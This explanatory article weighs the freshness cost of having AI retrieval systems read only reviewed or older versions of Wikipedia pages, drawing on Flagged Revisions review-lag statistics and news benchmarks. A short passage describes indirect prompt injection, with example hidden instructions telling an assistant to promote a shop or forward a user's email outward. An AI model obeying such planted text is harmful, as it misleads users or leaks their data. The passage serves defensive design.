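# Restricting AI retrieval to reviewed or older versions of web pages: what it costs in freshness

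## Reviewed revisions, old copies and live pages: what an AI system can be given to read

Many AI systems answer questions using web pages that they fetch when someone asks, and a web page often exists in several versions. Wikipedia keeps every *revision*, or saved version, of an article, along with its time and author. Some wikis also record which revisions a trusted editor has approved, and search companies and archives store their own copies of pages. Whoever runs the AI system can therefore choose which version it reads. Approved or older versions can keep out some of the vandalism that appears in the newest text, but they may also lack the latest facts.

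Gizmodo's *How Wikipedia's 'Deaditors' Sprang Into Action on Queen Elizabeth II's Page* reports that volunteers began updating her article within minutes of Buckingham Palace announcing her death in September 2022. Many of the changes were small. Central Florida Public Media's *Fastest 'was' in the West* (2022) describes editors racing to change the tense and add the date. Suppose the article had been on a wiki that shows the public only approved revisions, and the first person to record the death had no account. The live text would have included her death within minutes, but an AI system reading the approved revision would have told people she was still on the throne until a reviewer got to the edit.

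On 12 August 2026, at 9:47 UTC, an editor falsely wrote in the Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that an assassin had killed him that day. The claim stayed on the page until it was corrected at 10:29, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman 'Declared Dead' for 43 Minutes* (2026). For part of the day, Google's Knowledge Panel, the box of facts beside its search results, also listed Altman as dead. The screenshots show ordinary search results, not an AI-written answer, and the available timestamps do not establish when the false date of death appeared there or how long it stayed. Google explained that vandalism of public sources can affect what appears in Search.

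To a program that fetches text, a minutes-old edit that adds a date of death to someone's page looks the same whether it is true or a hoax. Knowing who made the edit is of limited help. haykranen.nl's *The 'deaditors' of Wikipedia*, which looks at 26 edits recording deaths, finds that anonymous editors are apparently quick to record a death, though most vandalism also comes from anonymous edits. The people who made the 26 edits usually hadn't written much about their subjects before. The sample is small, but it suggests that a filter that trusts only known authors would block some of the fastest accurate news along with most of the vandalism.

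### How a page becomes an answer

Answering from fetched text is usually called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The software turns the user's question into a search query. A search component, the retriever, then searches either the live web or an index of documents the company built beforehand, and returns the passages that match best. The software adds those passages to the language model's input alongside the question, and the model writes an answer from both.

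The system chooses which version of a page to use during retrieval, or the company chooses it earlier, when it fills its index. The model's input therefore usually contains one version of the page, with no sign of what the page looked like an hour before. The model's training is little help with recent events. If its training data ends in spring and someone dies in August, a retrieved passage that describes the person as alive will very likely lead to an answer that does the same. Such a *stale answer* matches the retrieved text but is no longer correct when it is given. A restriction can also leave the system with no answer because the approved page doesn't cover the event, or lead it to refuse because it has no source. The *freshness cost* of a restriction consists of the extra stale, missing and refused answers it causes.

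*Poisoned text* is text that someone plants so that an AI system repeats a falsehood or follows an instruction. Getting a system to repeat a falsehood takes no special technique. If a vandal edits a page to say that Altman is dead and the retriever returns that page, the model reports the death. The vandal may have had only human readers in mind, in which case "poisoned" is too strong a word, but the user gets the same false answer.

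A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in content that the system will retrieve, and the model may obey it as if the user had given it. The hidden instruction might tell any AI assistant to recommend a certain shop. If the assistant has access to the user's email, the instruction might tell it to forward the latest messages to an outside address.

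The damage an injection does depends mostly on the system's tools. A chatbot that can only write text can mislead its user, while an agent that can send, buy or delete things can cause harm directly. An injection can also be on a page where every fact is correct, so checking the facts would not find it.

### Four rules for choosing a version

A designer can pick among versions in four basic ways.

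| Rule | What it checks | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Newest revision | Nothing | Nothing |
| Last reviewed revision | That a trusted editor approved the change or made it | Every pending edit, true or false, until approval |
| Newest text that has survived a waiting period | That nobody reverted the change within a fixed time | Every change, corrections included, by that fixed time |
| Snapshot | Nothing | Everything saved after the copy, until someone makes a new copy |

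A *reviewed revision* is one that a trusted editor has approved, or that the software approved automatically because a trusted editor made it. A *pending edit* is a saved change that no trusted editor has approved yet. The *waiting period* is how long a change must last without being reverted before the system will use it. A *snapshot* is a stored copy of the page at one moment, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

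A snapshot has not necessarily been reviewed, though people tend to confuse snapshots with reviewed revisions. It preserves whatever was on the page when it was made, so on its own it does not lower the chance of reading something bad. A snapshot made at 10:00 UTC on 12 August 2026 would have caught the Altman article in the middle of the hoax. Volunteers fixed the live page 29 minutes later, but the stored copy would have described him as dead until somebody replaced it. A reviewed revision can also be very recent, even seconds old if a trusted editor has just saved it.

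A waiting period has the same problem if the system simply serves every page as it stood an hour earlier. At 11:00 it would serve the 10:00 text, including the hoax, even though the live page had already been corrected. The rule in the table instead requires each change to have lasted an hour. The assassination claim lasted 42 minutes, so the system would never have used it, but a true report of a death would also have had to wait the full hour. Applying this rule takes much more work than keeping copies, because the software has to follow individual changes through the page's history.

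Most websites offer fewer versions to choose from than Wikipedia does. A shop or a company blog publishes no revision history and has no outside reviewers, so the only choices are the live page and whatever copies somebody has stored. A system could build a history by fetching the page repeatedly and comparing the copies. But a version's survival is evidence that it can be trusted only if other people could have reverted it, and nobody else can revert changes to a page the attacker owns. This makes Wikipedia, and its review software in particular, the natural place to study how much freshness is lost by waiting for review.

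### How Flagged Revisions works

The software is Flagged Revisions, or FlaggedRevs, an add-on to MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation and its German chapter developed it, and German Wikipedia became the first language edition to use it, in 2008. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual set-up, which is easiest to follow by tracking one edit, such as a change from "is" to "was" in a biography.

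The software divides editors into trusted and untrusted, and what first happens to an edit depends on which kind of editor saves it. People without accounts are always untrusted, however many good edits they have made, and so are people with new accounts or very few contributions. Account holders become trusted automatically when they meet thresholds that each language community sets. On German Wikipedia, the thresholds include at least 300 revisions, with comments on at least 30.

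When a trusted editor changes a page, the software immediately marks the new revision as reviewed and shows it to every reader. Nobody else has looked at it; the approval is based on the editor's record. The software does this only if the previous revision was also reviewed, so a trusted editor's change made on top of a stranger's pending edit has to wait, which makes the reviewed version less fresh.

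If an untrusted editor makes the change, the software marks it as provisional and puts it in a queue. A volunteer with review rights compares it with the last approved version. As Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) describe in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, the reviewer can approve the edit by marking it as viewed or discard it by reverting it. A reviewer can also correct the text and publish the result. No button records a formal rejection, so a refused edit appears in the history as a reverted one. Until the reviewer acts, ordinary readers see the last approved version.

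Reviews vary in thoroughness. Reviewers look for vandalism and obvious sloppiness. Wikipedia's essay *Pending changes caveats* says that people working through the English edition's backlog are often not experts on the subject and cannot judge whether an edit is valid. On Finnish Wikipedia, a program named SeulojaBot approves edits automatically because the queue otherwise grows huge, according to *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python*, a Wikimedia Phabricator task page for replacing the bot's code. The rules on that page would pass an edit that was made by another bot or that changes nothing substantial. They would hold back an edit that links to a new domain or that a statistical model rates as likely to be reverted. A designer therefore can't assume that a human checked every "reviewed" revision, since a bot approved some Finnish revisions and others passed on their author's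 record.

According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Flagged Revisions has two modes. In one, readers who have not logged in don't see pending edits by default. In the other, everyone sees every edit immediately, and the software only records which revisions have been approved. The difference is large for a human reader but smaller for an AI system, because both modes record the latest approved revision and a retriever can request it from either kind of wiki. The risk is that a retriever that doesn't request it would get reviewed text from one wiki and unreviewed text from another, without anyone having chosen this.

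MediaWiki's help text, as it appears in Liquipedia's *Help:Flagged Revisions*, distinguishes a page's "stable" version, the latest with a sufficient flag, from its "current" version or draft. Adding "stable=1" to the page's address requests the stable version, and "stable=0" requests the current one, whatever the default. Administrators can change the default for a single page, so pages on the same wiki may show different versions by default. Another setting determines whether the stable version also uses stable copies of its templates, the shared blocks of text that many articles include. If that setting is off, a reviewed article can still display unreviewed template text.

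The revision a system receives may also depend on how it fetches the page. According to Wikipedia's essay on pending changes, the programming interface that search engines use to read Wikipedia always returns the newest revision, approved or not. If so, a system that uses this interface gets none of the protection that human visitors get on the same article. The essay is contributors' opinion and has no official standing, so a designer would do well to fetch a page with a pending edit through each route and compare the results.

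### Pending Changes on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia, the edition most likely to be consulted for an English-speaking user's question, never adopted the full system. It came close in January 2009, after anonymous edits falsely announced the deaths of two US senators, Edward Kennedy and Robert Byrd. Volunteers reverted one edit within five minutes and the other within four. The Signpost's *Jimbo requests that developers turn on Flagged Revisions* (2009) reported that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, still asked for the system, arguing that it would have prevented the nonsense entirely. He was probably right about what visitors to the site would have seen, since anonymous edits would have gone into the queue. But a poll on a limited trial went 429 to 281 in favour, short of the two-thirds that a Foundation official had named as the usual minimum, and many opponents objected on principle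 to an encyclopedia that not everyone could visibly edit.

English Wikipedia instead has *Pending Changes*, a narrower form of the same software that administrators switch on only for selected pages. According to Wikipedia's page on flagged protection and patrolled revisions, edits to these pages by unregistered or new editors, and any later edits by anyone, stay hidden from readers who have not logged in until a reviewer or administrator accepts them. An experienced editor's correction can therefore stay hidden because a newcomer's earlier edit has not been reviewed.

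Most English articles therefore have no reviewed revision, so a designer who adopts the rule "use the last reviewed revision" needs a fallback. Reviewed revisions are also least likely to exist where news breaks. Wikipedia's essay on pending changes recommends the tool for relatively low-profile pages and advises against it on pages that people edit often, because the queue grows too long. A famous person's article is edited especially often on the day they die. When vandals targeted the Altman page, volunteers chose semi-protection, which blocks edits from anyone whose account is less than four days old or has fewer than ten edits. This stops hoaxers but also keeps newcomers from adding true news, since their edits don't even enter a review queue.

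### What a designer has to decide

The designer first has to measure the *review lag*, the time between saving an edit and approving it, on the pages the system actually uses. The Signpost put German Wikipedia's backlog at 18 days in January 2009, and a lag that long needs a different policy from a lag of an hour. The designer then has to estimate how many questions need newer text than the policy would allow, because even a long lag does little harm if hardly anyone asks about recent events.

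The designer also needs to know which hoaxes and injections review or delay would stop, and which would still get through. With rough estimates of that protection and of the freshness lost, the designer can calculate a waiting period instead of guessing. A company that buys its search from a vendor must also find out whether the product answers from stored copies (*cached search*) or contacts the web when the question arrives (*live search*), since the vendor may already have made the choice.

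A system does not need a single rule for every question. It might read reviewed text by default and unreviewed text for breaking news, but then someone has to decide how to tell the user which kind an answer relies on. Attackers will also learn whatever policy the designer picks. They can try to get text read soon after they post it, or plant it early and wait until it is old enough to be read, so the designer has to ask whether the policy would still work against someone who knows it.

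## Measuring how long edits wait for review

Some wikis that use Flagged Revisions publish statistics on how long edits wait for review. German Wikipedia is a good place to start, because it is a large edition that applies the system to every article. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) carries the date 29 June 2024 and gives these waits for edits by people who had not logged in:

| Share of edits reviewed | Within |
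|---|---|
| 35% | 10 min 37 s |
| 50% (the median) | 29 min 28 s |
| 75% | 2 h 9 min |
| 85% | 7 h 45 min |
| 90% | 15 h 23 min |
| 95% | 3 d 15 h |

The mean wait was 26 h 42 min, more than fifty times the median.

### Why the averages differ so much

A small number of very slow reviews pull up the mean, and the table gives a rough idea of how slow. The edits between the 90th and 95th percentiles are 5% of the total and waited at most 87 hours each, so they add at most 0.05 × 87 = 4.35 hours to the mean. The same calculation for all the faster edits adds at most another 2.2 hours. The slowest 5% of edits must therefore account for about 20 of the 26.7 hours, which means they waited at least 400 hours on average, or nearly 17 days. A designer who looked only at the median would expect a stranger's edit to get through in half an hour, and would be wrong by days or weeks for one edit in twenty.

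The same page gives an average of 12 d 17 h for "pages with edits currently pending review". The software calculates this by averaging how long the oldest pending edit on each of these pages has been waiting. Edits that wait a long time dominate the average because quickly reviewed ones leave the queue almost at once.

A few very long waits can make the average age of edits in a review queue much larger than the median or mean wait. If strangers make 100 edits a day to a wiki, each to a different page, and reviewers approve 99 of them after an hour and the last one after 30 days, the median wait is one hour and the mean is about 8 hours. But at any moment the queue holds about 4 of the quick edits and 30 of the slow ones, so the average age of the edits in it is about 13 days. In general, if edits arrive at a steady rate, the average age of the backlog is the mean of the squared waits divided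 by twice the mean wait.

These averages are easy to confuse. A user on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track bugs, complained that Hungarian Wikipedia gave an average delay of 80 d 12 h in one sentence and an average wait of 25 h 48 min in the next, though the two seemed to describe the same thing. A designer needs the waits of individual edits to predict how long a new edit will wait for review. The age of the backlog shows how far behind the reviewed text is on a page that already has a pending edit.

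### A share of pages is not a share of questions

On 29 June 2024, 7,579 of German Wikipedia's 2,921,986 reviewed articles (0.26%) had edits waiting for review. The share of questions affected by reading only reviewed text may differ, because people don't ask about articles at random. As Tran and colleagues point out, time-sensitive topics such as breaking news account for a significant part of Wikipedia's traffic, and people also edit those pages most.

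Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions concern pages in the news, and 30% of those pages have a pending edit when someone asks. For the other 950 questions, the rate is the ordinary 0.26%. About 17 or 18 questions in 1,000 would then concern a page with a pending edit, which is nearly seven times the share of all pages that have one. The 50 in 1,000 and the 30% are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real values.

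The correction could also go the other way. Tran and colleagues suggest that some volunteers check the list of recent changes while others look after the articles that interest them. An edit that drops off the list before anyone checks it may wait a very long time, especially if its topic is unpopular. If so, many of the 17-day waits are on pages that hardly anyone asks about, while a busy page may often have pending edits that are reviewed within minutes.

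### Old figures under a new date

The German waiting times may be much older than June 2024. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Flagged revs Special:ValidationStatistics update doesn't work* (task T163107) describes a fault in the statistics page that affects at least all the Wikipedias with Flagged Revisions. The date at the top of the page shows when the software generated it, but the software can keep saving the same old waiting times. In April 2017, Hungarian Wikipedia's page had a current date but a median from December 2014 and a mean from April 2015. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Special:ValidationStatistics doesn't work properly*, Polish editors noticed the same problem, with figures that hardly changed between copies of the page from 2015, 2018 and 2020.

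English Wikibooks, a sister project for textbooks, is an extreme case. Wikimedia Phabricator's *flaggedrevs_statistics is never purged* reproduces its statistics for December 2020, which include a median wait of 11 days for edits by people who had not logged in. That median is based on 62 edits from one week in February 2009. This outdated sample doesn't affect the average age of the backlog, which was 495 days.

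A contributor who compiles reports across wikis suggested in Wikimedia Phabricator's *flaggedrevs_statistics is holding millions of rows while FR needs only a handful* that a series of waiting times with far fewer than 500 different values is probably broken. By late 2022, the German series had held only ten different means and six different medians, and every entry gave the same start time for its sample. The median on the June 2024 page differs from the median of about two hours in the database in April 2017, so the software must have recalculated it at least once in between, but the page doesn't show when. The German percentiles still illustrate how uneven the waits can be, but a designer shouldn't use them as current measurements.

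The page counts and the age of the backlog are more reliable. The contributor who reported the fault in 2017 said that both should be correct. The number of pages waiting also allows a rough check on the waiting times, because in a steady queue it equals the number of pages that enter per day multiplied by the average number of days they stay. With 7,579 pages waiting, an average stay of 26 h 42 min would require about 6,800 pages to enter the queue every day, or about 280 an hour. The five most active reviewers in the past hour had together made only 27 reviews. One hour is a small sample, and reverting an edit can also take a page out of the queue. Still, the gap is a reason to count how many pages enter the queue before trusting the mean.

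In an older bug report about Pending Changes, FT2.wiki wrote that the statistics showed average waits of several days within about two days of the feature's introduction. FT2.wiki found no article in the logs with a wait anywhere near that long. The software may have counted switching on the protection as the first review of the previous edit, even if that edit was weeks old. Faults in the statistics can therefore make review look slower than it is, as well as hide a change in speed.

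Volunteers wrote patches for the 2017 fault, but the patches were still unmerged three years later, and developers abandoned them. The Wikimedia Phabricator task *Add flagged revision status statistics to Wikistats 2.0* proposed adding the figures to Wikimedia's official statistics service. A developer lowered its priority to "low" in March 2020.

### How much editions differ

Tran and colleagues collected waiting times from the 11 language editions that publish them. Their caption describes the figures as waits for pages with pending edits, but the Russian row shows that at least some are waits for edits by people who had not logged in. Its mean of 478 hours and median of 326 hours match, to the hour, values that had been in the database for those edits since December 2016. The last column below, added to test for broken series, gives the number of different means that each edition's series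 had held by late 2022.

| Edition | Mean (hours) | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Different means by late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 826 | 48 | 794 | 4,159 | 3 |
| Alemannic | 1 | under 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Belarusian | 6 | 2 | 12 | 26 | 2,627 |
| Bosnian | 158 | under 1 | 6 | 1,530 | 5,426 |
| Esperanto | 358 | 42 | 528 | 874 | 2 |
| Georgian | 34 | 21 | 54 | 145 | 645 |
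| German | 10 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 10 |
| Hungarian | 26 | 4 | 22 | 127 | 4 |
| Polish | 10 | 2 | 13 | 43 | 9 |
| Russian | 478 | 326 | 684 | 732 | 2 |
| Ukrainian | 1,493 | 648 | 3,415 | 4,073 | 3,479 |

Only the Belarusian, Bosnian, Georgian and Ukrainian series pass the test. The Esperanto row also contains an error, since Tran and colleagues give a 35th percentile of 108 hours, which is longer than the median.

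Albanian Wikipedia appears very slow, with a mean wait of 34 days and one edit in twenty waiting at least 173 days, but its series had only three means, so it is unclear from the table which year these figures describe. The evidence of slow review is stronger for Ukrainian Wikipedia, where half of the edits waited at least 27 days and a quarter waited at least 142. An AI system that read only reviewed text in Ukrainian would usually be about a month late with a fact added by someone whose edits need review.

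The fault does not affect the page counts, which show that the differences between editions are real. In 2022, Russian Wikipedia had an average of 338,369 reviewed articles with pending edits, or 19% of all its reviewed articles, compared with 0.26% for German Wikipedia. The Russian backlog was 92,064 articles in 2011 and grew almost every year. Using the last reviewed revision would therefore withhold the newest edits on about one in five reviewed articles in Russian, but on very few in German.

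### Pages with nothing reviewed

On English Wikipedia, Pending Changes protected only a few thousand of about eight million eligible pages in 2023. Wikipedia's information page on pending changes still said in December 2025 that relatively few articles had this protection. A system restricted to reviewed revisions would therefore have almost no English Wikipedia text to use, and its fallback would supply nearly all the text. Designers can get the current list of protected pages from Special:StablePages.

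On the pages that do have review, edits rarely waited longer than one or two days as of February 2025, and the queue was usually empty, according to the information page. English Wikipedia has 9,023 accounts that can review, including administrators, according to its page on reviewing pending changes. German Wikipedia had 22,025 users with editor rights in June 2024, though it has less than half as many articles. The short English queue is therefore a poor guide to how long edits would wait if the system covered every article.

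Even a wiki that reviews everything has new articles that nobody has reviewed yet. Flagged Revisions shows readers the newest text of these articles because they have no approved version. German Wikipedia had only 119 such articles in June 2024, but Russian Wikipedia had about 71,000 in 2022, 4% of its total. A contributor on Wikimedia Phabricator thought reviewers should check these articles first but probably do the opposite, since checking a small change takes less effort than checking a whole article.

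The gap matters most for events that need a new article, such as an earthquake or an unknown candidate's election victory. If a newcomer starts the article, a system that reads only reviewed text has no article about the event to retrieve. It may then answer from an older page about the region or the office, which would be accurate but omit the event. A designer should count these cases separately, because they have no earlier reviewed text from which to measure a lag.

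### One pending edit can hold back later ones

Pending edits also delay later edits that would not have needed review. Suppose a newcomer changes a football player's goal count on Monday, and on Tuesday an established editor records the player's death. Until somebody reviews Monday's edit, readers who are not logged in and any AI system that reads the reviewed revision will see neither change.

A software maintainer whom Tran and colleagues interviewed called this a fork, in which logged-in users see one version of the page and everyone else sees the other. If more edits pile up, the approved version falls further behind, and the next reviewer has more to check. The waits in the German table cover only edits by people who had not logged in, so they would miss the Tuesday edit. The age of the backlog is a better measure here because it is counted from the oldest pending edit on the page.

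On English Wikipedia, the software prompts a reviewer who edits a page with pending changes to deal with those changes too. If any editor, even one without an account, undoes them all by restoring the last accepted version, the software accepts the result automatically. Restoring that version discards good edits along with bad ones, so a cleared queue doesn't always mean that new facts were accepted.

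### Why communities limited the system

After a one-year trial, German Wikipedia's community voted 905 to 362 to keep Flagged Revisions. Other communities became less willing to use it, and in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped deploying it on new wikis. To find out why, Tran and colleagues studied archived discussions and interviewed seven people, most of them administrators.

Workload was one reason. English Wikipedia's editors concluded in 2009 that they had too few people to review changes to hundreds of thousands of articles. The software treats all untrusted edits as equally in need of review, so a spelling correction on a rarely read page waits in the same queue as news of a politician's resignation. Some smaller communities that couldn't keep up asked for readers to see the newest revision by default. This removed the delay, but it also made vandalism visible again and gave established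 users less reason to review.

Many editors also objected to a new class of users who could approve or block other people's work, and they feared that beginners would leave if their edits didn't appear at once. The evidence for that fear is weak. Hungarian Wikipedia turned the system off for a time in 2017 to see whether more new editors would stay, and its administrators reported no noticeable effect. A member of Wikipedia's moderation tools team told Tran and colleagues that he had asked for the data behind the Foundation's decision and found only a general feeling that the system was bad.

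Reviewers also disagreed about whether they were supposed to catch vandalism or check facts. One interviewee was the only person maintaining the software's code. Indonesian Wikipedia voted in 2017 to switch to a limited version like the English one, but developers didn't make the change until 2021.

An AI company can read reviewed revisions without making newcomers' experience worse, so that objection doesn't apply to it directly. The problems of labour and maintenance still apply, because the company relies on volunteers who can stop reviewing or change the settings, and it would need to notice when that happened.

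English Wikipedia's editors also approved a narrower proposal called deferred changes in 2016. Bots and filters would have sent only suspicious edits to reviewers, and the rest would have appeared immediately. The proposal went dormant a year later because nobody had done the technical work.

### What automatic approval could change

Wikimedia Finland is rewriting SeulojaBot, the Finnish approval bot that began as a hackathon experiment in 2016, so that it can work on several editions. The project's task page, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Outreachy 31*, set the first quarter of 2026 as the target for retiring the old program. Some of the proposed rules could shorten queues considerably. The new program, PendingChangesBot, would approve an edit that restores a version identical to one already approved by a reviewer. Its developers are also investigating how to handle edits whose content no longer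 appears in the latest version. These edits can hold back later changes even though they contain nothing left to check, so clearing them would help with blocked queues.

Important news would probably benefit less from the bot. The rules would hold back edits that link to new domains, have a high predicted risk of being reverted, or use words that have never appeared in that language edition. A true report of a sudden event could easily fall into one of these groups. The bot could therefore greatly reduce the median wait without shortening the wait for the edits that matter most for freshness.

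Faster approval could also let more hoaxes through. The old bot judged whether a change was substantial by checking whether the article already contained all the changed words. By that test alone, changing "is" to "was" in a biography would usually pass, because "was" already appears in the text. Another rule might still catch the edit, but if the lag falls after a wiki adopts the bot, a designer should check what kinds of edits the bot approves.

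In January 2026, the project's graph of review statistics still needed polishing and deployment, according to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026). Wikimedia Phabricator's task *Add FlaggedRevs API:Review support to Pywikibot*, which would let a common Wikipedia programming library submit reviews for the bot, was still open in June.

### Measuring the lag on one's own pages

The published wait times are unreliable and cover the wrong mix of pages, so a designer should measure the lag on the pages that the system's users ask about. A few weeks of logged questions, preferably including a major news event, are enough to start.

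1. For each question, record the time and every wiki page that the retriever returned. Keep repeated questions in the log, since a page that answers 500 questions should count 500 times.
2. At that moment, save the number and time of the page's newest revision and of its latest reviewed revision. It is safer to do this live than to reconstruct it later, because English Wikipedia's page histories permanently lose the marks of acceptance when an administrator switches Pending Changes off.
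3. If the page has no reviewed revision, put the question in a separate "not covered" group. Entering its lag as zero would make the worst-covered wiki look the freshest.
4. If the newest revision is pending, subtract the time of the oldest pending edit from the time of the question. Wikimedia's database stores that edit's time in a field named fp_pending_since. The result is how long the reviewed text had been behind when the user asked.
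5. Follow each pending edit until someone approves or reverts it. If it is still waiting when the study ends, record its wait as "at least" that long. Leaving it out would remove the slowest cases and make review look faster than it is.
6. Divide the number of questions that met a pending edit by the number of all questions, and report the "not covered" share beside it. Then give the median, 90th and 95th percentiles of the lag across the affected questions, separately for each language and for pages in the news.

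## Estimating how many questions need newer text

A pending edit doesn't always matter to the person asking. If someone asks where a footballer was born and the pending edit corrects his goal count, the approved text answers the question as well as the newest text would. After counting the questions that draw on pages with pending edits, a designer still has to find out how many of them need information that only the edit contains.

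### Sorting questions by how fast their answers change

FreshQA, a test set that Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023, sorts questions partly by how fast their answers change. People wrote its 600 questions, and its maintainers update the answers. For a policy that delays text by hours or days, four classes are useful:

| How the answer changes | Example | Effect of reading day-old text |
|---|---|---|
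| Never | Where was this player born? | None, unless the old text contained an error |
| Slowly, over years | Who is the prime minister? | A wrong answer just after a change |
| Quickly, over days or weeks | How many goals has he scored this season? | A wrong answer after most matches |
| During an event under way | How many people has the earthquake killed? | A wrong answer, or none |

FreshQA cannot show how common each class is among real questions, because its writers chose the mix. The answers in its "fast-changing" group also change more slowly than the name suggests. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) gave the 154 questions in that group to models without internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 47.4% correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 46.8%. The models may have guessed some, but many of the answers probably hadn't changed since the training data ended. A review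 delay of a few hours would rarely matter for questions like these.

The class also depends on when someone asks. "Who is the British monarch?" had the same answer for seventy years, then changed on a September afternoon when many more people than usual were presumably asking. Classifying the question as changing "slowly" would miss the one day when the delay mattered.

A question whose answer never changes can still need new text. For example, LiveNewsBench includes a question about which US agency attacked a dock in Venezuela in 2025. Once known, the answer doesn't change, but no page written before the attack contains it. It therefore helps to record when the current answer first became available, along with the question's class. If the approved text is newer than that and includes the answer, the restriction doesn't make the answer outdated.

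### Tests built from current news

For *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected news articles from the previous 24 hours and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. The set for 22 March 2025 has 2,350 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 25%. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 54.0% without the articles. When given the article behind each question, most models above roughly 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 90 to 95%.

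The score without articles is so high partly because questions about news stories can ask about old facts. One OKBench example asks when Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which happened in 1957. The people who checked the questions also rejected one that asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. A designer who assumed that every question about a person in the news needs fresh text would overestimate how many do.

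LiveNewsBench was designed more carefully to exclude answers a model learned in training. Zhang and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's current events archive and gathered articles about each from roughly 100 news outlets. A model then wrote questions that require more than one article, and one of the authors checked them until 200 had passed. Those 200 questions cover events in November and December 2025. The tested models could make up to five searches and open up to five pages per question.

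| Model | Correct without internet | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

Search accounts for most of the accuracy on these questions, though GPT-OSS-120B gained only 17 points from it. Fresh text is little help to a system that can't find or use it. The search software also matters, since GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% through OpenAI's own search service.

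The models also searched more often than they opened pages, and they often answered from the short extracts in the search results. A rule about page versions has to cover those extracts. If it applies only to opened pages, unreviewed text can still reach the model through the search results, or an old extract can contradict a newer page.

Both benchmarks compare recent text with no text, so they don't measure the effect of using text from an hour or a day ago instead of current text. LiveNewsBench also avoids questions whose answers may still change, which are the ones a delay affects most. But a designer could adapt the method by writing questions from today's news and asking them several times, each time hiding all text less than an hour, a day or a week old. Writing and checking the 2,350 OKBench questions cost about $4.21 in model fees, so repeating this daily would be affordable.

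### From event to page, and from page to review

News appears in the reviewed version of a page only after someone adds it and the edit is approved. Restricting the system to reviewed text adds only the wait for approval, because until someone edits the page, the newest revision is as out of date as the approved one.

In *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?*, Fetahu, Anand and Anand (2015) compared *New York Times* articles from 2001 to 2007 with the history of English Wikipedia. For each person, place, organisation or other subject, they subtracted the date of its first mention in the newspaper from the date its Wikipedia page appeared. The differences came to centre on zero but were widely spread, with some pages appearing more than a year before the first mention and others more than a year after. Pages about events usually appeared soon after the first report, though not necessarily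 within hours, because the paper's "low lag" class includes anything under a month.

People who become known through an event may get a Wikipedia page later than the event does. Fetahu and colleagues found that about 12% of the subjects linked from event pages got their own page only after the event page existed. Wikipedia had a page about the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on the day it happened, 7 January 2015, but the page on the cartoonist Corinne Rey appeared five days later. The 12% is a rough guide to how often events lead to new pages, because the researchers assumed that the event was the reason for every later page. They also dated only the creation of pages, so the study doesn't measure how quickly editors update existing pages.

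Wikipedia can have an article about a large event within minutes. After an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan in March 2011, Japanese Wikipedia had an article in six minutes and English Wikipedia had one in less than an hour, according to a study by Keegan, Gergle and Contractor that Fetahu and colleagues summarise.

*Wikipedia as a Time Machine* (Whiting, Jose and Alonso, 2014) reports two estimates of how far Wikipedia runs behind Twitter. One study used hourly page views and found an average lag of about two hours, while the other used the live stream of edits and found a lag within 30 minutes. The 30-minute figure is more useful here because the edit stream is a better guide to when the text changed than page views, which show when readers arrived.

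Whiting and colleagues also give the times for two famous cases. The first tweet about Whitney Houston's death appeared at 00:15 UTC on 12 February 2012, the Associated Press confirmed it at 00:57, and her Wikipedia page mentioned it at 01:01. When Pope Benedict XVI resigned, somebody edited the English Wikipedia article at 10:58, a minute before Reuters tweeted the news. Whiting and colleagues note that slow cases have been studied less. An obscure person's page could easily stay wrong for months.

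In Houston's case, the edit came four minutes after confirmation, so a half-hour wait for approval would have accounted for nearly all the delay. The same wait would hardly matter if nobody recorded an obscure official's resignation for three weeks. Review is therefore likely to reduce freshness most on pages that people update quickly, unless reviewers are equally quick there.

Text on such pages goes out of date fast, but the number of edits is a poor substitute for the number of readers who needed them. The Signpost published an analysis of the English article on the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. During the first burst of coverage, people made an average of 18.57 edits an hour, so a copy one hour old would have lacked about 19 edits. The second burst came in November, after a grand jury decided not to indict the officer. Nearly half a million people visited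 the article in one day, but editing averaged only 7.21 edits an hour over that burst.

### What an outdated passage does to an answer

When the approved text is out of date, the retriever usually still returns a passage, and the passage contains the old fact. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested what models do with such passages. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences in which a fact had changed, then generated questions with both the current and the outdated answer. Another model graded each response as "perfect", "missing" if the tested model said it was unsure, or "harmful" if the response was wrong or misleading.

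The table shows the model's results when it received the passage with the current fact and two irrelevant passages, and when it also received one outdated passage.

| Model | Perfect, without outdated passage | Perfect, with it | Harmful, without it | Harmful, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

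In every case, the models had the current answer, along with today's date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most current information. Including one old passage still more than tripled the share of harmful answers. A system that reads approved Wikipedia text alongside live news could create the same conflict, for example if the Wikipedia text describes someone as alive and a news site reports their death.

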